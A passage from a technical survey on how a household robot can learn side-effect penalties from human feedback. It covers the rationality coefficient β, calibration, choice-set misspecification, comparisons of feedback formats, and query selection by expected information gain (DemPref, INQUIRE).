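If the answers are independent of one another once the penalty function is fixed, the robot can multiply their probabilities:

P(penalty function | answers) ∝ P(penalty function) × Π P(answer i | penalty function, βᵢ)

Each answer has its own coefficient, βᵢ, which can depend on the format. In the doormat example, where both penalties start out equally likely, the comparison raises the probability that the doormat matters to 80%. Adding the demonstration raises it to 94%, and adding the stop brings it to 99%. These figures are too high if the answers share a cause. For example, an owner who likes the view from the clean route may both demonstrate it and prefer it in a comparison, in which case the second answer adds little evidence.

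Jeon and colleagues point out that the choice of feedback format can also be evidence. An owner who switches the robot off when they could have redirected it probably thought that stopping was better.

The value of β matters most when an answer is wrong. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. Under the true one, option A is better than option B by 1, and under the false one, B is better than A by 1. The person picks B by mistake. The robot then gives the truth a probability of 1 / (1 + e^β):

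| β that the robot assumes | Probability of the truth after one wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.007 |

If every answer has the same β, one right answer exactly cancels one wrong one. The coefficient then affects how sure the robot is, but not which hypothesis it favours. With several formats, it can affect both. Suppose three comparisons point to the truth and one demonstration points away from it, and treat the demonstration as a choice between the same two options:

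| β for comparisons | β for demonstrations | Probability of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.997 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.12 |

A robot that trusts demonstrations too much reaches the wrong conclusion even though three of the four answers were right.

The coefficient β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A designer who measures β with penalties of 5 and 10 can't reuse that value with penalties of 1 and 2.

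### Measuring β with a known reward

Researchers often set β to 1, or use one value for every kind of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues tested whether β is worth measuring. In their *calibration* phase, they give a person a made-up reward and ask for feedback as if that reward were the person's own. Since the reward is known, only β has to be estimated, and they choose the value that makes the person's feedback most probable.

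For example, suppose a person answers 20 comparisons in which the options differ by 1, and gets 16 right. The best estimate of β is ln(16/4), or about 1.4. With 14 right it would be 0.85, and with 18 right it would be 2.2, so 20 such answers give only a rough estimate. If all 20 are right, the estimate is infinite and the designer has to set an upper limit. If β is low, using pairs with larger differences can make the estimate more precise.

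Ghosal and colleagues first tried this with simulated people on a 10-by-10 grid of coloured cells, where the reward depended on the colour. A simulated person gave five answers for each of four known rewards. The robot then learned an unknown reward from five more answers, choosing among 1,000 candidates. The fitted values of β were off by about 0.05 on average. When people were unreliable, the robot did much better with the fitted value than with the default of 1, and about as well as with the true value. This held for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops.

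### The cost of trusting people too much

Assuming too high a β did more harm in these simulations than assuming too low a β. Ghosal and colleagues offer three propositions to explain why:

1. If the person always chooses the best option, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate (no other reward makes the choice more probable), whatever β the robot assumes.
2. The robot becomes more confident as the assumed β rises.
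3. If the person chooses an option that is worse than the best by d, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most e^(−βd). This limit shrinks exponentially as β rises.

The third proposition generalises the example of the wrong answer, where d was 1. The first two are too strong as stated. Suppose the doormat's true penalty is 5, the robot is also considering 8, and the owner correctly prefers the clean route. With β = 0.5, that answer has a probability of 73% if the penalty is 5 and 92% if it is 8, so the true penalty is not the maximum-likelihood estimate. The proof of the first proposition does not account for the denominator of the choice formula. The proof of the second compares only the extremes of β, and confidence need not rise steadily between them. In this example, the robot considers both penalties equally likely when β is 0 or extremely large, but leans towards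 8 in between.

The simulations directly support the advice to err on the low side, so it doesn't depend on these proofs. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for a different learning method on grid worlds. With little data, the method worked best when it was deliberately set to treat the expert as less rational than they were.

A wrong β does less harm when data is unlimited. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that an agent that knows a person's behaviour exactly can assume the wrong β and still rank all policies correctly. But a side-effect penalty may also need the right scale. Suppose the owner compares actions by their damage alone, and the robot assumes half the true β. Given enough answers, it will learn penalties that are twice their true size. A planner that puts the task first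 would still choose the same routes, but one that adds steps and damage would accept detours up to twice as long as the true penalties justify.

Ghosal and colleagues saw a related effect. When the default β was too low, the robot's behaviour was barely worse, but the numbers in its learned reward were less accurate.

### When comparisons tell more than demonstrations

Ghosal and colleagues found that a demonstration, which is a choice among a huge number of routes, reveals more than a comparison of two routes only if the person is reliable. When people were unreliable, comparisons were more informative, even if β was the same for both formats.

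To see why, suppose the owner minds noise in one of two hallways, and the robot has to learn which. The owner could demonstrate any of 20 routes. Two of them have rewards of 1 and −1, and the hallway that matters determines which route gets which reward. The other 18 have a reward of 0 either way. If the owner demonstrates one of those 18, the robot learns nothing about the hallways. This happens about 90% of the time at β = 0.2, but only 11% of the time at β = 5. A comparison can show the owner just the two informative routes.

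However, the robot has to know which pair to show. If the owner might mind any of 50 things, most pairs will be irrelevant, whereas a reliable demonstrator can give information about all 50 in one trip. In a small example from Ghosal and colleagues, comparisons were better when β was below about 1, and demonstrations were better when it was higher.

The coefficient therefore affects both what a robot should ask and how it should interpret the answer. To separate the two effects, Ghosal and colleagues gave simulated robots the correct β for only one of these steps. In one test, people were far more reliable in comparisons (β = 10) than in demonstrations (β = 0.1), and the robot assumed β = 1 for every kind of feedback. Using the correct values to choose questions then made a large difference. In another, the robot assumed β = 10 when the true values were between 0.1 and 1, and using the correct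 values to interpret answers mattered more.

### A test with seven people

Ghosal and colleagues then ran a study with seven people, who each gave 25 demonstrations followed by 25 comparisons, spread over five made-up rewards. They deliberately made demonstrations hard by having the agent move six times a second and keep its last direction unless the person pressed a key. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how long each route spent on each colour.

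The researchers fitted β on four of the rewards and tested the robot on the fifth, repeating this for each reward. Compared with the default of 1, the fitted β improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02). It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The clearest improvement came when the robot could choose between the two formats (p = 0.0001).

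Those p-values may make the evidence look stronger than it is. The study had 35 trials, but each person contributed five, so the trials are not independent. Everyone also gave comparisons last, after 25 demonstrations had given them practice with the grid. The researchers built the difference in difficulty into the interface, so the study shows that measuring β helps when formats differ a lot in reliability, but it doesn't show how much they differ in ordinary use.

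### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Boltzmann rationality treats mistakes as random, but many human errors are systematic. An owner who never looks behind the kitchen door will miss the same stain every time. Assuming a low β only delays the damage from such errors. At β = 0.2, the learner gives the truth a probability of 0.45 after one wrong answer, 0.12 after ten, and 0.007 after 25, the same as after a single wrong answer at β = 5.

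Ghosal and colleagues tested three systematic biases in simulated people. Short-sighted people gave too little weight to later rewards, people with an "extremal" bias attended mainly to the most intense moments, and optimists or pessimists misjudged how likely good outcomes were. For demonstrations, fitting β helped with the first two biases but not with optimism or pessimism. When a simulated person was both short-sighted and extremal, the results were:

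| Model of the person | Regret |
|---|---|
| Default, β = 1 | 0.37 |
| Fitted β | 0.11 |
| Exact model of both biases | 0.05 |

A regret of 0 means that the robot does as well as if it knew the true reward, and 1 means that it does no better than acting at random. Fitting β removed most of the avoidable loss here, but in many other cases it still did much worse than the exact model. Under some strong biases, every candidate reward explained the person's behaviour about equally well, and no choice of β could identify the right one. The benefit also depended on the feedback format. Fitting β helped when a short-sighted person gave comparisons but made little difference when they used an emergency stop.

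So a fitted coefficient can reduce the harm from some biases without describing them correctly. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) also objects that a fixed β treats bias as uniform noise, in its case when people compare AI outputs. It proposes varying β to give less weight to answers that are less likely to reflect what people want. A household robot could similarly assume a lower β for feedback about any room the owner can't see. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues for a larger change, to models that include people's limited reasoning and the reasons they act on.

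### Options the person never considered

The choice formula also requires the robot to know which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet without noticing a cheaper packet nearby. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

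The same thing can happen with routes. Suppose the owner doesn't know about the clean route and demonstrates the doormat route because it is better than ruining the rug. If the robot also considers only the doormat and rug routes, the probability that the doormat matters falls from 50% to 45%. If the robot assumes that the owner rejected the clean route as well, the probability falls to 24%.

Freedman and colleagues used simulated grids to test several kinds of mismatch between the options a person really had and the set the robot assumed, with 24 cases of each. They measured regret as the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the real options. The median regret was 0 for every kind of mismatch, so assuming the wrong set often made no difference. But when the person couldn't choose the best option and the robot's set contained all of the person's options plus others, the average regret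 was 0.23. When each set also contained options that the other lacked, the average was 2.06 and the worst case was 24.7.

Those extreme losses can occur when the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's set. In one example, the person could demonstrate only poor routes and picked the one that crossed slightly less lava. The robot's set contained that route and several shorter ones with less lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted long routes and as much lava as possible, the opposite of the truth.

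Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options, which makes this reversal less likely. Errors are still possible, and the robot in the doormat example went wrong because its set was too large. They also suggest that the robot could check its assumptions with the person, for example by asking whether they knew about the other route. Comparisons reduce the problem because the robot shows the person both options, although the person may still overlook something in one of them.

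### Preferences and irrationality can look the same

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, raise a more basic objection. They describe a person as a reward plus a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's biases. Any reward can explain any behaviour if the robot pairs it with a suitable planner. An owner who walks around the rug may want to protect it, may have no preferences and simply follow a routine, or may want to ruin it and fail every time.

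The choice formula has the same ambiguity. Reversing the signs of both β and the reward leaves β × reward unchanged, so an owner with β = 1 who dislikes ruined rugs behaves exactly like an owner with β = −1 who enjoys them. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the ambiguity remains even if the robot knows the person's behaviour perfectly, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

A preference for simple explanations isn't enough to separate what a person wants from their biases. Armstrong and Mindermann show that some absurd explanations, such as that a person wants exactly what they do at each moment, are about as simple as any explanation of the behaviour can be. They also argue that a realistic account of human biases must be more complex, though they acknowledge that this argument is mostly qualitative.

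They conclude that the robot needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that observation alone can't supply. People must share some of these, since they often agree about one another's aims and mistakes. Methods for learning side-effect penalties already make several such assumptions: that β is not negative, that no damage has a penalty below 0, and that an owner who says "severe" means it. The robot can still learn a penalty, but more feedback can't replace these assumptions. Severity labels require them too, because speaking is also behaviour that the robot has to interpret.

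### Whether calibration carries over

Calibration avoids some of this ambiguity by telling people which reward to pursue, but they may be more or less reliable with a made-up reward than with their own preferences. An owner may take more care over a real rug than over a red square on a screen, but may also answer less consistently about the rug because nobody has told them what it is worth.

The study with seven people tested only whether a β fitted on some made-up rewards carried over to another made-up reward with the same interface. In the simulations, the fitted β stayed about the same across rewards for short-sighted people but varied more for optimists and pessimists. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that they chose calibration because it is simple, and that it may be difficult in some settings.

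The robot could instead estimate β and the penalty together, as Bobu and colleagues do to detect missing features. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also suggests learning β from demonstrations as future work. Estimating both still requires assumptions to distinguish an unreliable person from one with an unusual preference.

The robot could also repeat some questions. A person who independently gets each comparison right 80% of the time will agree with their earlier answer 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. The robot could use this rate of agreement to estimate their reliability without knowing the right answers. But this detects only random mistakes. An owner who always overlooks the same stain would agree with themselves every time and appear perfectly reliable.

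### Changing the question instead of the model

Designers can also try to make people's answers fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* by asking people to compare short stretches of a delivery game. Most methods assume that people add up the reward within each stretch, a model called *partial return*. The *regret* model instead assumes that people judge how far each stretch departs from the best decisions.

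The difference matters for a side-effect penalty because an owner who judges decisions may reject both the push over the rug and the harmless turn towards it.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways to steer people towards one model or the other. They displayed the partial return or regret of each stretch, trained people to calculate it, or reworded the question. The table shows whether people's choices fitted the intended model significantly better than a control group's:

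| Change | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | 39–43 | yes | yes |
| Train people | 10 | yes | yes |
| Train people, then switch to a different game | 10 | yes | no |
| Reword the question | 9 | yes, slightly | no |

Displaying the quantity is impractical because the designer would need to know the reward that the robot is trying to learn. Rewording the question is the easiest change. The researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage people to add up rewards. This is similar to asking an owner whether a step itself does damage.

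Training people to calculate regret did not carry over to the new game. The researchers suspect that the training tired people out, but the control group also already tended to judge by regret, which left less room for improvement. Rewording the question worked less predictably in a version of the game with random teleports, where neither new question moved people significantly towards its intended model and one moved them significantly towards a different model.

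A closer fit between people's answers and the preference model did not always produce a better reward. People trained to use partial return followed that model closely, but the robot learned a worse reward from their answers than from the control group's. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of identifying the right reward from partial returns. They had also taught participants the true reward, so the study does not show whether rewording helps people express their own preferences.

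### Separate coefficients for a side-effect penalty

No published study seems to fit a separate β for each feedback format when learning a side-effect penalty. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* combines several formats to learn such a penalty, but it turns every answer into a severity label for a classifier.

Work on learning whole rewards comes closer to modelling the reliability of each kind of feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes six feedback formats as choices, in the style of Jeon and colleagues. *MAVRL* (2026) uses separate coefficients for comparisons and demonstrations, but the researchers chose the values, rather than measuring them, to simulate people. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same β in its probabilities for demonstrations, comparisons, stops and corrections.

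A designer could adapt the calibration method by giving an owner a made-up list of penalties, such as 10 for wool, 5 for doormats and 0 for bare floor. The owner would use that list to answer some questions in each format, and the robot would fit one coefficient per format before asking about the owner's real preferences.

A robot that uses a random forest has no β to fit, but it could weight each label by how often its feedback format produced the right label during calibration. The weight would reflect both the person's errors and those of the labelling rule, such as the false labels that corrections produce. A lower weight would limit the influence of those false labels, but they would all still err towards penalising harmless actions.

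## How the formats compare in accuracy, bias and effort

A robot could use calibration to decide how far to trust each format, but a designer also has to decide which formats to offer. The 2021 survey *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* notes that researchers have proposed many ways for people to teach machines but have rarely discussed how these methods compare. The only direct comparison for side effects seems to be one that Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein published in 2020 and expanded in 2022.

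### Accuracy on two simulated tasks

Saisubramanian and colleagues built five versions each of the box-pushing and driving tasks, with the rugs and puddles in different places. They gave each agent up to 7,000 answers in one format, then compared the damage its new plan did with the damage done by an agent that never asked anything and by one with a perfect model of the damage. They also compared the agents that explored a simulator instead of asking people.

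| Source of the penalties | Avoidable damage | Unavoidable damage (box-pushing only) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact penalties for random pairs | much less damage after 500 answers | similar |
| Strict approval | much less damage after 500 answers | worse, because mild and severe damage look the same |
| Lenient approval | less effective, because it misses mild damage | similar |
| Corrections | effective with few samples | similar |
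| Demonstrations | better than no feedback, but more of them did not always help | as good as the other formats |
| The agent's own exploration | effective after a reasonable number of episodes | as good as exact penalties for random pairs |

Demonstrations did relatively well when damage was unavoidable. The researchers had removed every harmless path to the goal, so a careful demonstrator had to cross some mildly harmful floor to avoid the severely harmful kind. Because the agent records a penalty of 0 wherever its own action matches the demonstration, it would tend to penalize mild damage less than severe damage, whereas strict approval penalizes both equally. This may explain the result, but Saisubramanian and colleagues did not test it.

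*A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* reports similar results for driving with unavoidable damage, but the 2022 paper leaves them out because the car can always avoid splashing anyone by slowing down. Both papers' descriptions of the task support the later explanation, so the evidence on unavoidable damage comes only from box-pushing.

It is also hard to say how much more efficient one format is than another, because a "sample" means something different in each. An approval gives the robot one label. A correction in a state with four actions gives it four, so 500 corrections can produce 2,000 labels, and the robot records more whenever the person lets an action pass. For exploration, a sample is a whole episode, so 100 episodes of 20 steps each yield 2,000 exact penalties. The 2020 paper adds that corrections take more effort to collect because somebody has to watch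 all the time, so a format that needs fewer samples may still take more of the owner's time.

Even 500 answers is a lot for worlds this small. If the box-pushing robot can move in four directions, a 15 by 15 map has 225 × 4 × 2 = 1,800 combinations of location, direction and whether the robot has the box, so 500 answers could cover more than a quarter of them. No owner could label that large a share of the combinations in a furnished house.

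A program supplied all the feedback in these tests, so there were no errors from inattention, fatigue or forgetting. The differences between formats therefore come from how the agent turns feedback into labels and where it collects that feedback. Human mistakes could change the ranking. Corrections are the most vulnerable to them, because the procedure treats an uncorrected action as acceptable even if the person wasn't paying attention.

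### Where each format collects its labels

Saisubramanian and colleagues also mapped which states each format gathers data from in the driving task. Each map shows the possible states along one axis, with darker shading for those the agent asked about most often. The maps cover 7,000 queries for human feedback, or 100 episodes for exploration.

Exact penalties and approvals have the broadest coverage, because the agent picks the states it asks about at random from the whole state space. Corrections come from states along the robot's route, and demonstrations from states along the person's. Exploration has the narrowest coverage, even for the agent that acted at random 90% of the time. Random steps mostly cancel out, so after 25 of them on an open grid, a robot is typically only about five cells from where it started.

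Labels collected along a route are not independent, since each step begins where the last one ended. Suppose wool covers 20% of the floor in a house, and one trip in five crosses it. Ten labels from random places would all miss the wool 11% of the time, while ten labels from a single ten-step trip would miss it 80% of the time. With 50 labels, random places would almost certainly include the wool, but five separate trips would miss it about a third of the time.

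Those figures are based on the robot going somewhere different on each trip. If it delivers a box along the same route each time and its moves always succeed, the second trip only repeats the labels from the first. The total number of labels is then a poor measure of how much the robot has learned.

Correlated labels can also make the penalty model look better in cross-validation than it is. If some steps from a trip are in the training data and their neighbours are in the test data, the forest is tested on steps very similar to those it was trained on. A low error then shows that it can predict damage on a familiar route, but is weak evidence of how well it predicts damage in the kitchen. Holding out whole trips instead of individual steps would give a more realistic estimate.

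Narrow data did little harm in the simulations, where the exploring agents learned enough close to their usual routes. It is riskier when the robot must take a long detour, because the new route may lie entirely outside the labeled area.

Exploration doesn't require anyone to answer questions, but the designer has to write the penalties into the simulator and may get them wrong or leave some out. A robot exploring a real house could discover damage only by causing it, and would still need someone to tell it that it had ruined a rug.

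### Six formats for learning a whole reward

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* compares a different set of formats on a larger scale. The agents learned complete rewards, with no separate task reward or side-effect penalty, so the results apply only indirectly here. The six formats were:

- a *rating* from 1 to 10 for a stretch of behaviour
- a *comparison* of two stretches
- a *demonstration* by an expert
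- a *correction*, which replaces a stretch with a better one
- a *description*, which gives a score to a type of situation and action
- a *descriptive preference*, which says which of two such types is better.

The tests used ten simulated environments: six with walking, running or swimming bodies, three with highway driving, and one with a robot arm. The researchers generated feedback using expert agents and the true reward instead of collecting it from people. For each format, they generated 10,000 pieces of feedback, trained a neural network to predict reward from them, and then trained a new agent to maximise the predicted reward. Stretches of behaviour were at most 50 steps long.

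Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations did in the swimming task. In three environments, some formats produced agents as good as the experts. In others, including the swimming task and one with a four-legged walker, the agents did much worse than those trained on the true reward. Comparisons, the usual choice in this field, had no general advantage.

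Descriptions had an advantage because the researchers produced them by sorting all the recorded situations and actions into 10,000 groups and giving the network the average true reward of each group. This information is close to the exact-penalty benchmark in the side-effect experiments, and just as hard to get from a person. The researchers acknowledge that collecting descriptions from real people would be a challenge. The nearest practical equivalent is probably a severity label for a type of floor.

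The researchers then added random errors. For most formats they disturbed the underlying rewards before generating the feedback, and for demonstrations they disturbed the recorded states and actions. They measured how well each learned reward correlated with the true one. The correlation fell only a little for descriptions and more for ratings and comparisons. Rewards learned from demonstrations had a lower correlation even without the added errors, but the errors reduced it less.

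Moderate errors sometimes even improved the resulting agents, especially with corrections. The researchers suggest that the errors mostly reversed nearly equal pairs, which stopped the network from learning too much from trivial differences.

This test shows which formats tolerate errors of roughly similar size, but not which formats people get wrong most often. The added errors may also be milder than real ones, because the test reverses only close comparisons. This leaves out misclicks and misunderstood questions, which can reverse easy comparisons as well as hard ones. The paper notes that its method may underestimate human error for this reason.

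How closely a learned reward matched the true one was also a poor predictor of how well the agents performed. With a simulated humanoid, some agents performed almost as well as the experts even though their learned rewards correlated poorly with the true one. This can happen because a reward with the wrong values can still favour the right actions. With the four-legged walker, the correlation was high but the agents were mediocre.

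The size of a side-effect penalty matters if the planner adds it to the task reward. A penalty of 2 for wool would keep the robot off the rug when another route is the same length, but not when the other route is five steps longer and each step carries a penalty of 1.

Combining formats had mixed results. The researchers averaged the predictions of all six networks, and in another version gave less weight to the more uncertain networks. The combination matched the best single format on a running task but did no better than the average single format on a walking task.

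An earlier trial, which used feedback on single steps of the running task, suggests one reason. Every pair of formats that left out corrections did better than either format alone. Corrections were the weakest format in that trial, and adding them to other formats tended to worsen the results. Using more formats can therefore make a robot perform worse if one of them is misleading and the robot gives every format equal weight.

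"Correction" means different things in the two sets of experiments, which may explain why corrections looked efficient in the side-effect experiments but did poorly in the larger study. In box-pushing, one correction labels every action in a state, while in the larger study it indicates only that one stretch of behaviour was better than another.

### What each format asks of people

*Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* measured human effort, which neither earlier comparison involved, in a study with 30 people and a robot arm. Participants practised four formats by answering four sample queries in each, then filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task feels. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high), approval averaged 2.11 and demonstration 2.62. This was the only statistically significant difference between two formats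 (p = 0.026).

The paper also describes corrections as requiring substantial effort, but their ratings did not differ significantly from those for approval or any other format. The choice of format accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the ratings. Both averages are also near the bottom of the scale, which is unsurprising after four queries. An owner might rate the effort higher after hundreds of queries.

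Saisubramanian and colleagues expected demonstrating a whole route to be easier than correcting or supervising a robot. The robot-arm study can't confirm or rule this out, because each demonstration was only a single safe movement. The arm moved to a position, and the participant guided it from there by hand. To give approval, participants watched a clip and pressed yes or no. Some of the difference in workload may therefore come from having to push an arm rather than click a button.

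*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) found a much larger physical difference. Twelve people who compared robot behaviours rated the physical demand at 3.8 on average, while twelve who demonstrated by moving an arm rated it at 31.7 (p = 0.002). These scores come from the same questionnaire as the seven-point ratings but use a longer scale. Comparisons also had a lower overall workload, and there was no evidence that they took more mental effort. However, the two groups took part in different studies, because the demonstrations came from the earlier experiment by Merker and colleagues.

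Adding an explanation to the robot's questions significantly reduced the workload for people who answered comparisons (p = 0.002). An owner may find a well-explained comparison easier than a bare request for approval, so ranking formats by effort may be unreliable unless the questions are equally clear.

A count of answers also leaves out the time people spend waiting for questions. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), people taught a robot either with demonstrations alone or with demonstrations followed by comparisons. They thought the second method produced a better robot and preferred to use it, but did not rate it as significantly easier (p = 0.297). Several complained about the time the system took to prepare each comparison, about 45 seconds. At that rate, 20 questions would mean 15 minutes of waiting. One participant also found it tricky to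 understand the comparison questions.

Formats with different units can be compared by how much time they take. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) converts feedback on video games into hours of human work, assuming that a person can give 750 labels an hour and that demonstrations run at 15 frames per second. If an owner could approve robot actions that fast, 500 answers would take 40 minutes and 7,000 would take more than nine hours. The 10,000 comparisons in the six-format study would take about 13 hours. An hour of demonstration would record 54,000 actions, though most would be nearly identical to the ones just before and after.

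The same study shows that the value of an hour spent on one format can depend on the others. In several games, extra labels improved the agent's score if it also had demonstrations. In the racing game Enduro, extra labels helped only without demonstrations. The agent could easily outplay the person who gave the demonstrations, so they counteracted the labels. The same conflict could arise if a robot has already found a route with fewer side effects than the one its owner uses.

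Effort can also affect accuracy. In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021) found that mental load and perceived usability differ significantly between ways of teaching a machine, and noted that such factors can affect data quality. If an owner gets tired of correcting a robot, the labels will probably get worse during the session. A single reliability coefficient measured at the start would not reflect the decline.

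People may also do better with a choice of formats. Beierling and Vollmer (2024), in *The Power of Combined Modalities in Interactive Robot Learning*, report that people perceived the formats differently and that combining them significantly improved both learning and usability. In the version published in 2025, according to a summary by Beierling, 33 people without specialist training each taught a robot to play minigolf over 40 trials. One group could only say which attempts they preferred, while the other could also guide, correct or demonstrate, among other options. The second group received all the extra options together, so we can't tell which one was responsible for any difference between the groups.

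### The formats side by side

The table lists the labelling rules from the side-effect experiments and, for comparison, marked stretches and the agent's own exploration. "Severity" means whether the robot can learn directly from a single label that one kind of damage is worse than another.

| Format | What the robot records | Assumption behind the label | Where the labels fall | Severity | Supervision needed | Typical error |
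|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact penalty | a number for one action | the person can put a number on damage | anywhere | yes | answers to questions | inaccurate numbers |
| Approval | one action is acceptable or unacceptable | the person judges only the damage done by that action | random places, or where the robot has just been | no | a yes or no for each action | mild damage counts as severe (strict) or as none (lenient) |
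| Annotated approval | none, mild or severe for one action | the person applies the labels consistently | as for approval | yes | a yes or a severity for each action | misjudged severity |
| Correction | the named action is safe and all others are severe | only one action is safe, and silence means consent | along the robot's route | no | constant watching | harmless alternatives count as severe |
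| Annotated correction | as for correction, with a severity for the interrupted action | as for correction | along the robot's route | for the interrupted action only | constant watching | other harmless actions still count as severe |
| Demonstration | the robot's action is severe wherever it differs | every difference is about damage | along the person's route | no | the person does the task | habits count as safety, and avoided places get no labels |
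| Ranking | one action is safe and the other severe | exactly one of the two does damage | wherever the robot chooses a pair | no | one choice for each pair | a safe action counts as severe when both are safe |
| Marked stretch | each step gets the label of its stretch | all steps in a stretch are equally good or bad | along the recorded route | only if the person grades the stretch | a review afterwards | harmless steps at the edges count as bad |
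| Own exploration | the simulator's penalty for one action | the designer wrote the right penalties | near the robot's usual route | yes | none during learning | penalties that are missing or wrong |

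## Choosing which form of feedback to request

No format in the table is best in every column, so a robot may learn more by switching between them. An owner could demonstrate the task once to show roughly what matters, then answer a few quick questions about the doormat. To decide what to request, the robot has to estimate how much an answer in each format would teach it and how much effort it would take the owner.

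### Expected information gain

The usual estimate is the *expected information gain*, the average amount by which an answer would reduce the robot's uncertainty about the penalty function. Write w for a possible penalty function and c for a possible answer. The expected gain from a query is

Σ P(w) Σ P(c | w) log₂ [P(c | w) / P(c)]

The first sum runs over penalty functions and the second over answers. P(c | w) is the probability that the owner gives answer c if w is their penalty function, and P(c) is the average of that probability over all the functions the robot considers possible. The result is in bits, where one bit is the information in a reliable answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

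Suppose the penalty could be 10 or 0 for wool and 5 or 0 for the doormat. The four combinations are equally likely, so the robot has 2 bits of uncertainty. The owner weighs steps and damage equally and makes no mistakes. The robot can ask the owner to compare the direct route with the doormat route, which takes 10 units of effort, or to demonstrate the task, which takes 20.

| Wool | Doormat | Route preferred in the comparison | Route demonstrated |
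|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | direct | direct |
| 0 | 5 | direct | direct |
| 10 | 0 | doormat | doormat |
| 10 | 5 | doormat | clean |

The comparison always leaves two possibilities, so it gains 1 bit. The demonstration leaves two possibilities half the time and one the rest of the time, so it gains 1.5 bits on average. However, the comparison gains more per unit of effort, 0.1 bits against 0.075. Two comparisons, the second between the doormat route and the clean route, would narrow the possibilities to one for 20 units of effort. Starting with a demonstration and asking for that second comparison only when it is needed takes 25 units on average.

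Mistakes lower the gain. If the owner answers 10% of comparisons wrongly, the gain from the first one falls from 1 bit to 0.53. A question that the owner can only answer by guessing has a gain of 0, because each answer is just as likely under one penalty function as under any other. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* gives the example of a car that asks whether to merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. This splits the range of possible speeds in half, but nobody can tell the two speeds apart. Earlier methods chose the questions that could eliminate the most reward functions, and these were often hard to answer.

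A harder question can still save time overall. *Beyond Labels* (2026) compares ways of teaching a program which words are positive and which are negative. A label alone carries at most 1 bit of information and takes a person about 4.4 seconds. A question that combines a label with a selection from four words carries up to 3 bits and takes about 6.5 seconds. The program needed 1,310 label-only questions to reach 75% accuracy but only 468 combined ones, which works out to about 95 minutes of answering for the label-only questions and 51 for the combined ones.

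### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

The simplest strategy is to fix the order of feedback types in advance. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* proposes DemPref, which uses a few demonstrations to form a rough belief about the reward and then refines it with comparisons. The paper includes a proof that this order gains the most information. The robot can aim a comparison at whatever the demonstrations left unclear, but it has no control over what a person demonstrates. Under DemPref's stopping rule, the robot stops asking when the next answer would not be worth the effort of getting it.

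The proof is about information, not effort, and in the example above the robot did better without a demonstration. The order may also not carry over to side-effect labels. An earlier version of *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* tested pairs of formats in both orders. Demonstrations followed by corrections led to less damage on a small budget when a robot had to push a box past hazards, but demonstrations worked better after corrections when a robot had to get past vases. These demonstrations supplied labels only through demo-action mismatch, so they probably gave a much poorer overview than DemPref gets from a whole route.

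### INQUIRE

Callaghan (2023), in *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*, describes INQUIRE, the result of a collaboration with Fitzgerald and colleagues, who published it in 2022. INQUIRE has no fixed order. It learns a whole reward and chooses each query as follows:

1. It samples possible trajectories from the robot's current state, along with reward functions that fit the answers so far.
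2. For each format, it finds the query with the highest expected information gain. The formats are demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and yes-or-no verdicts on a trajectory.
3. It divides each gain by the logarithm of the format's cost and asks the query with the highest result.
4. It updates the reward functions to fit all the answers, including the new one.

The formats are comparable because INQUIRE treats every answer as accepting some trajectories and rejecting others. It then applies the choice formula to each format with the same rationality coefficient, β = 20.

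Callaghan tested INQUIRE on four simulated tasks, including landing a spacecraft and placing toppings on a pizza, with 20 queries and a simulated teacher that always gave the best answer available. When every format was assigned the same cost, INQUIRE's requests mostly followed the fixed order. In three tasks it requested one demonstration and then mainly comparisons. In the fourth, which did not allow demonstrations, it requested corrections for the first 14 to 18 queries and then comparisons. When the assigned costs were 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a verdict, it requested many more verdicts.

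On average across the tasks, INQUIRE learned more accurate rewards than DemPref or any single format. Its advantage was clearest when every query started from the same state and a second demonstration would mostly repeat the first. But the test may understate how well a fixed order can do, because this version of DemPref chose its comparisons by the older elimination method rather than by information gain, which the paper on DemPref recommends.

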